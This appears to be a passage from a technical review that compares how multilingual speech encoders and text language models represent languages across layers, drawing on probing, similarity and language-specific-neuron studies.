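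The drop is small, and the score's absolute level is hard to interpret. Canonical correlation finds the sums of features that match best, and with hundreds of features it can produce high correlations even between unrelated recordings unless there are many more pairs than features. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with mismatched pairs, which would show how much of the 0.89 comes from shared content. They also acknowledge that some of their automatically found pairs may differ in meaning.

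SVCCA and retrieval also measure different things. SVCCA weights each language's features separately, so two languages can score 1 even if they encode the same information in completely different features. Retrieval with SeqSim compares the features as they are. Training could therefore make the features for meaning more similar across languages, which helps retrieval, while making the other features less similar, which lowers the SVCCA score. Scale may also matter, since Sun and colleagues' model trained on about 860 hours of speech in languages other than English, compared with 680,000 hours in total for Whisper large-v2.

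Sun and colleagues looked for the directions that best distinguish languages at the last encoder layer. Along these directions, languages with plenty of data occupied separate regions, while those with only a few hours shared one. The model translated these low-resource languages poorly. Swedish, with 2 hours of data, scored 1.1 BLEU when translated into English, compared with 3.2 for a model trained on Swedish alone. This happened even though the multilingual model had also trained on German and Dutch, which are closely related to Swedish. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model had too little data to develop features specific to Swedish. If so, some specialisation in the upper layers is useful, and similarity between languages there can mean that the network has learned little about them.

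The trend reversed in the decoder, where the average similarity between target languages rose from the first layer to the last in translation from English. This goes against the idea that layers become more language-specific towards the output. But languages with similar writing systems, such as Arabic and Persian, were the most alike there, so some of the similarity is in spelling rather than speech.

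### Probes trained on all languages but one

A direct way to test for shared features is to train a probe on some languages and run it on another. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) applied this test to nine self-supervised models, most of them multilingual, and to versions of some of them trained further on transcription. A linear probe takes a layer's average output for a sentence and predicts the vector that SONAR, a separate text encoder, gives to the English translation. The probe succeeds if its prediction is closer to the right sentence's vector than to any other test sentence's. There are 350 test sentences, so chance is about 0.3%.

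They compared a probe trained on the test language with a leave-one-out probe trained on every other language in the set. If a layer represents meaning the same way for all languages, the second probe should do as well as the first. The table gives average accuracy in percent for 39 non-English FLEURS languages.

| Model | Probe trained on the test language | Probe trained on the other languages |
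|---|---|---|
| XEUS, self-supervised | 33 | 15 |
| Omnilingual ASR 7B, self-supervised | 30 | 33 |
| Omnilingual ASR 7B, after training on transcription | 82 | 57 |

For the self-supervised Omnilingual model, leave-one-out probes, which were trained on every language except the test language, identified meaning slightly more accurately than probes trained on the test language itself. But the leave-one-out probes had about 40 times as many training recordings. When Krahn and Fosler-Lussier cut these to one language's worth, accuracy fell to 14.8%, about half that of the probe trained on the test language. So the model has some features for meaning that languages share, but each language also has its own features that the leave-one-out probe misses.

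Training on transcription raised both figures and opened a gap of 25 points between them. Meaning became much easier to decode, even in a language the probe had not been trained on, so alignment improved in absolute terms. But most of the gain was in features specific to each language. This fits the OWSM comparison, in which training on transcription without translation produced only weak alignment.

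Much of this specialisation is a constant offset for each language, like the one in the earlier three-feature example. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier removed such offsets by subtracting each language's average vector from its recordings. Across eight Omnilingual models trained on transcription, this raised leave-one-out accuracy from 41.9% to 54.9% for languages with the most transcribed speech, and from 17.3% to 31.4% for those with the least. For the self-supervised versions, it changed accuracy by only one or two points. Transcription training therefore seems to move whole languages apart as well as change how the models represent meaning in each one.

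Names that sound alike across languages do not explain the results. After the researchers replaced every name in the target sentences with a phrase such as "the place", the leave-one-out probes on the self-supervised Omnilingual 7B model were still right 31% of the time, compared with 6% for WavLM, a model trained only on English. Recording conditions are a bigger concern. On Bible recordings with one reader per language, probes trained on the test language averaged 48% even with WavLM, probably because they could use regularities in that reader's voice.

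In the smallest self-supervised Omnilingual model, meaning was easiest to read at layer 14 of 24, and in the largest at layer 28 of 128. Accuracy fell after those layers, as the final layers returned to features closer to the audio. After training on transcription, the best layer was deeper and the later layers kept the information about meaning. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier ran the leave-one-out test at only one layer per model, so it does not show whether meaning becomes more language-specific from layer to layer.

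### English as an intermediate language

A network could align languages without using neutral features, by turning every language into something close to English. Whisper might do this, since English is the only language it is trained to translate into. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in spoken language models, which use an adapter to connect a speech encoder to a large language model. The adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model uses for pieces of text. For each adapter vector, the researchers found the closest piece of text in the language model's vocabulary.

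In SALMONN, which uses Whisper's encoder, more than 90% of the closest pieces were English, whatever the speaker's language. For example, the closest pieces for the French sentence "il est mort à Osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday) included "him", "died" and "Sunday". In Qwen2-Audio, which also started from a Whisper encoder, the closest pieces included many Chinese ones as well as English ones. Both models produced translations and words with related meanings even for languages the combined model had not been trained on.

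Phi-4-Multimodal's closest pieces were also mostly English, but they tended to sound like the words. French "mari" (husband), for instance, produced "mixtures", "aris" and "ari". The model's encoder had been trained on speech recognition in several languages but not on translation, which Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest explains the difference.

This agrees with the matched OWSM models but is weaker evidence, because the three spoken language models also differ in their adapters, language models and training data. The method could explain at most about half of the words, depending on the model and language. Since even Phi-4's sound-based pieces were English, some of the preference for English must come from the language model rather than from translation training. The finding still limits what alignment can show, because a representation centred on English can serve many languages and still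 depend on the language that dominated training.

*POTSA* (2025) tested a penalty for differences between languages at different depths of such an adapter. The penalty improved translation most when it applied only to the lower adapter layers. Applying it to all the layers gave the worst results of the five strategies compared. *POTSA* attributes this to a conflict in the upper layers, which are also trained to produce accurate text. The experiment supports a mild form of the claim for adapters, that layers close to the text output need some freedom to represent languages differently.

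### Word stress

Most of these studies concern meaning, and a network may treat other properties of speech differently. In *Word stress in self-supervised speech models*, Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2025) trained classifiers on XLS-R to tell stressed from unstressed vowels in two-syllable words. In Dutch, English and German, stress can fall on either syllable and sometimes distinguishes words, as in Dutch "canon" (a set of cultural works) and "kanon" (a cannon). In Hungarian and Polish words of this length, stress almost always falls on the first syllable.

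They sampled the convolutional output and Transformer layers 5, 11, 17 and 23 of 24. Classifiers did best at layer 17 when tested on their training language, and at layer 23 when tested on the other four languages. Layer 23 also had the smallest drop in performance when the language changed. This reverses the pattern the claim predicts, since the lower layers tested were more language-specific.

Layer 23's features transferred better than the convolutional output. If layer 23 had done well because the top layers of XLS-R become more like the input again, the two should have transferred about equally well. Bentum and colleagues suggest that stress becomes more abstract in the deeper layers. That is plausible, but a classifier for Hungarian or Polish could also succeed by detecting the start of a word. This would help with the other languages too, because at least 75% of their two-syllable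 words are stressed on the first syllable.

The languages also remained distinguishable at every layer. When the researchers compared the classifiers' performance across all five languages, those trained on the same language grouped together, even at the convolutional output. For phones, by contrast, Gubian and colleagues found an effect of language only within the Transformer. Stress may depend on the language from the start because languages signal it with different cues. For example, duration was a strong cue in Dutch, while no simple acoustic measure worked well in Hungarian.

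### Emotion

*A Layer-Anchoring Strategy for Enhancing Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (Upadhyay, Busso and Lee, 2024) compared English and Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts that listeners had labelled as neutral, happy, angry or sad. For each emotion and layer, it calculated the cosine similarity between the two languages' features in 12-layer versions of WavLM and Whisper's encoder. The features were most alike in WavLM's later layers, such as layer 11, but in Whisper they were most alike in layers 1 to 5. Comparing individual vowels showed the same patterns.

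Multilingual training cannot explain this in WavLM, which was trained only on English. In Whisper, it need not contradict the retrieval results, where the last layer aligned languages best. The podcasts were not translations of each other, so the comparison measures how close the two collections are overall, whereas retrieval measures whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to other sentences. Whisper's early layers could score highly on the first measure by representing all speech in much the same way, without distinguishing one sentence from another. Comparing the angry recordings in one language with the sad ones in the other would show how much of the similarity depends on emotion.

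Aligning the most similar layers still worked better than aligning the least similar ones. Upadhyay and colleagues trained an emotion classifier on English and tested it on Mandarin, using a penalty during training that made the features of the two languages vary in similar ways at three layers. With WavLM, the classifier recognised an average of 60.2% of the examples of each emotion when they aligned the most similar layers (8, 9 and 11), and 58.0% when they aligned the least similar (5, 6 and 7). With Whisper, the averages were 59.7% for the most similar layers (1 to 3) and 57.7% for the least similar (7, 10 and 11). The differences are only about two points, but they favour late layers in WavLM and early layers in Whisper, so the best depth for transferring emotion recognition between languages depends on the model.

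## Multilingual text models

All the networks discussed so far take audio as input. If text models also have general lower layers and specific upper ones, the pattern is probably a general property of deep networks. If they don't, the pattern may depend on the kind of input.

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of Transformer layers, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. As in Whisper, every language uses the same weights, so any specialisation has to arise in training.

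Most studies look for this specialisation in single neurons. Each Transformer layer has an attention part, where a token can use information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A "neuron" is usually one unit of the feed-forward part, and it fires when its activation is above zero. A neuron that fires only on French text is evidence against the third reading (language-invariant), because its output reveals the language. It also means that part of a shared layer is used mainly for French.

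### Activation-probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common way of finding such neurons:

1. Run text in each language through the model and record how often the neuron fires, as a share pₖ of the tokens in language k.
2. Divide each share by the sum of all of them, p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ, so that the results add up to one.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ, which is low if the neuron fires mainly in one or two languages.
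4. Select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out any that seldom fire in every language.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens, 5% of Spanish tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens. Dividing 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05 by their sum gives 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071. With natural logarithms, the entropy of these values is 0.13 + 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.51. A neuron that fired equally often in all three languages would have the highest possible entropy, ln 3 = 1.10.

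If all the firing rates were a hundred times lower, the result would still be 0.51, so the last step leaves out neurons that seldom fire. In the largest model Tang and colleagues studied, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language to be kept.

Because the method always selects about 1% of neurons, it shows where a model's most selective neurons are, but not how many selective neurons the model has. The results also depend on which languages the researchers choose, since a neuron that fires for every Slavic language will seem specific to Russian if Russian is the only one they include.

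### Early and late layers in LLaMA-2

Tang and colleagues applied the method to the 80-layer LLaMA-2 70B, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They found about 23,000 language-specific neurons. Layer 2 had about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each.

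Research on multilingual text models suggests that the bottom layers convert the languages into a shared representation and the top layers convert it back into the tokens of one language. This became the standard account of these models. It contradicts the claim that the lower layers learn language-independent features, because it places those features in the middle layers.

The full counts are less symmetrical than this description suggests, and most of the specialisation was in the upper layers even here. If we count a neuron once for each of its languages, layers 1 and 2 have 22% of the total, layers 3 to 47 have 14%, and layers 48 to 80 have 64%.

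BLOOM 7B is a clear exception in the same paper. This 30-layer model, trained on a more even mix of languages, had no language-specific neurons in layers 1 to 4 and very few in layers 5 to 20. The last four layers had 83% of them. By this measure, BLOOM closely fits the pattern of general lower layers and language-specific upper layers.

### Fewer early neurons in newer models

Studies of newer models mostly find the BLOOM pattern. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 21 languages and four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse. In Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers, numbered from 0), the neurons were mainly in layers 17 to 28, with only small peaks around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for the version of this model trained to follow instructions, with most of the neurons in layers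 24 to 28.

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) used the same procedure and the same six languages to compare older and newer models. Llama-2-7b had a second peak of language-specific neurons in its bottom layers, while Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b had most of theirs in the upper layers. The difference therefore comes from the models, not the choice of languages.

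*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes the newer models differently. It reports a U-shaped distribution, with language neurons concentrated in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 0 to 3 had 146 entropy-selected neurons, about 3% of the roughly 4,600 selected (1% of the model's neurons). The table compares these counts with those of Tang and colleagues.

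| Model | Number of layers | Share of language-specific neurons in the lowest four layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 26% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 80 | 24% |
| BLOOM 7B | 30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 3% |

An early peak may remain in Llama-3.1-8B, but it is much smaller than in LLaMA-2.

In *NeuronMoE*, Li and Yanaka (2026) found a large early peak in another recent model, the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. They ranked neurons by the measure that Nakai and colleagues applied to SeamlessM4T, rather than by entropy, and selected the top 1,000 for each language from the attention and feed-forward parts together. Layer 0 had 322 of the neurons for English but only 21 for Greek, 8 for Turkish and 8 for Hungarian. The last seven layers had 417 of the neurons for English and between 765 and 890 for each of the other three languages. The early peak therefore consists almost entirely of neurons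 for English, the language that dominated the model's training.

### What may explain the change

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that neurons are distributed differently across the models because of differences in architecture or training data. The balance of languages in the data cannot explain why Llama 3.1's distribution is more like BLOOM's than LLaMA-2's. English made up 33.7% of BLOOM's training data and 89.7% of LLaMA-2's, but Gurgurov and colleagues put the non-English share of Llama 3.1's at only about 5%. The amount of data might explain it. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for LLaMA-2, so even a small non-English share contains a lot of text.

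Vocabulary size is another possible explanation. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 and BLOOM about 250,000. A small vocabulary breaks text in many languages into short fragments, sometimes single bytes, and a model may need early language-specific neurons to combine them into words. With a larger vocabulary, more words have their own vectors from the start. This explanation fits the models in the table, but they also differ in many other ways. A proper test would be to train two models on the same text with vocabularies of different sizes.

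The pattern also depends on how a language-specific neuron is defined. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much removing a neuron changes a layer's output, and selected the neurons that mattered for every document in a language. In Mistral, the number of these neurons fell in the attention parts of the middle layers but stayed about the same at every depth in the feed-forward parts. Entropy counts cover only the feed-forward parts, where this measure shows no dip.

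### Switching neurons off and on

A neuron can fire mainly in one language without helping the model use that language. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied the entropy method to ParsBERT, a model trained on Persian, and found that Japanese had the most language-specific neurons in almost all layers. These neurons probably respond to unfamiliar characters, since ParsBERT can hardly have learned much Japanese.

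Researchers therefore set the selected neurons to zero and observe what the model can no longer do. Tang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions and had GPT-4 grade its answers from 1 to 10. The table gives average grades for three languages.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Chosen at random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
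| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The selected neurons matter most for their own language. But removing the French neurons hurt performance in Spanish almost as much as removing the Spanish ones, so "language-specific" can mean specific to a group of related languages.

Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect using their own method of selecting neurons. They switched off about 0.13% of the neurons in Vicuna, a model based on LLaMA-2, and its average score for summarising text in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37. When they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead, the score was 26.7.

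Activating language-specific neurons can change the language of a model's output. LLaMA-2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the activation of its Indonesian neurons to their average level for Indonesian text, the share of answers in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer questions in a different language from the one used in the question. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero and added the target language's average activations to that language's neurons. This succeeded 42% of the time when they used the most selective 1% of neurons and 55% when they used 5%. It worked better for languages such as Chinese and German that probably had more training data. When they suppressed the English neurons during English questions, the model sometimes answered in Spanish,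 French or Russian instead. Many answers stayed in English, so other neurons also help determine the language.

These experiments change neurons throughout the model at once, so they provide little evidence about how the layers differ. In a newer model, most of the selected neurons are in late layers, and changing the output language may not require changing earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues ran a more informative experiment in which they switched off language-specific neurons only in the first layers, where they think the model interprets the question. Reading comprehension fell by 14% in languages other than English and stayed stable in English. Some early neurons in these older models are therefore necessary for processing particular languages.

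### Shared middle layers

If the middle layers have few language-specific neurons, a text and its translation should have more similar representations there. Tang and colleagues found this in LLaMA-2 70B, where the similarity rose quickly in the first layers, peaked and then fell towards the output. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* reports the same pattern for multilingual BERT, an older 12-layer model, with a peak at layer 8.

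In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) dispute that the middle layers are language-free. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged each sentence's vectors and compared the result with the average for each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of sentences were closest to the average of their own language, even though Spanish and Portuguese are very similar.

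This rules out strict invariance in the middle layers, but the languages could still share most of their features. A constant offset for each language, as in the speech models of Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, would be enough to produce the result, even if the rest of each vector encoded meaning in the same way across languages. Martins and Dunn did not subtract each language's average vector and then match translations, which would test for this.

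What the languages share also depends on which language dominated training. When Zhao and colleagues converted each layer's output into the nearest tokens, non-English questions produced mostly English tokens in the middle layers. In Chinese Llama, a model focused on English and Chinese, they found that Chinese took over this role.

Separately trained models test the fourth reading (independent of training language) more directly. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* compares three BERT models, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. Each processed *The Little Prince* in its own language. Because the models' features have no common order, the researchers learned a rotation from one model's vectors to another's on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest. Measured against untrained models, the average correlation was 0.054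 at the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 at the last layer.

The BERT models trained on different languages differ most near the input, where the speech models differed least. The two results are not fully comparable, because the speech studies played the same recordings to every model, whereas each BERT model was given a different translation of the story. The low correlation at the first layer may largely reflect the difference between the texts.

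### Scripts, tokens and sound

The argument for depth assumed that inputs in different languages have much in common, which is true of audio but not of text. English and Chinese share few tokens, and even a shared token can differ in meaning between languages, as with "pain", which means bread in French. The first layers of a text model therefore have to map words with similar meanings to similar representations before later layers can process the languages in the same way. SeamlessM4T fits this explanation, since its German-selective units come earlier in the text encoder than in the speech encoder.

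BLOOM and Llama 3.1 seem to contradict the explanation, because they also process many scripts yet have few language-specific neurons in their lowest layers. But the token vectors can separate the languages before any neuron fires, which would explain how Martins and Dunn could tell languages apart so well at layer 1 of a recent model. A low number of language-specific neurons is therefore poor evidence that a layer is language-invariant.

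Some neurons near the input respond across languages. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an English-specific neuron for the idea of a state in layer 0 and a multilingual one in layer 2. For the idea of a capital, the English-specific neuron was in layer 3 and the multilingual one in layer 4. Another language model wrote the neuron descriptions, so these descriptions are approximate, but they suggest that Llama starts combining languages within its first few layers.

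Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested the role of script by converting text in languages such as Hindi into Latin letters and repeating the entropy method on Llama-3.2-1B. The neurons selected for the two scripts were almost entirely different, whereas they should have been mostly the same if they responded to Hindi as a language. Averaged over languages, the overlap (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) peaked at about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean.

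Many supposedly language-specific neurons respond to particular written forms. Script may also explain why Gurgurov and colleagues found 781 neurons for Hindi and 681 for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 298 for Spanish and 269 for French. Most of these neurons are in later layers, so they may help the model write a script as well as read it.

Even after conversion to Latin letters, however, the other languages' neurons had almost no overlap with those of English. A common alphabet is evidently not enough, perhaps because the model receives tokens rather than letters, and Hindi in Latin letters still has different tokens from English. Verma and colleagues examined only neurons selected for being specific to a language, so their results don't show how much the languages share in the rest of the network.

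A model that reads bytes instead of tokens would remove the effect of the vocabulary, but not of the script, because the standard encoding uses different byte values for Hindi and English letters. Phonetic transcription would come closer to audio, since similar sounds would have the same symbol in every language. Researchers could train one model on ordinary spelling and another on phonetic transcriptions of the same sentences. If the format of the input explains the difference between speech and text, the language should be harder to identify from the lowest layers of the phonetic model than from those of the spelling model.

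The reverse experiment would rearrange the frequency bands of a speech recogniser's spectral features before training, using a different fixed order for each language. This would lose no information, but the languages would no longer share an input format, so language-specific features should appear in the lowest layers.
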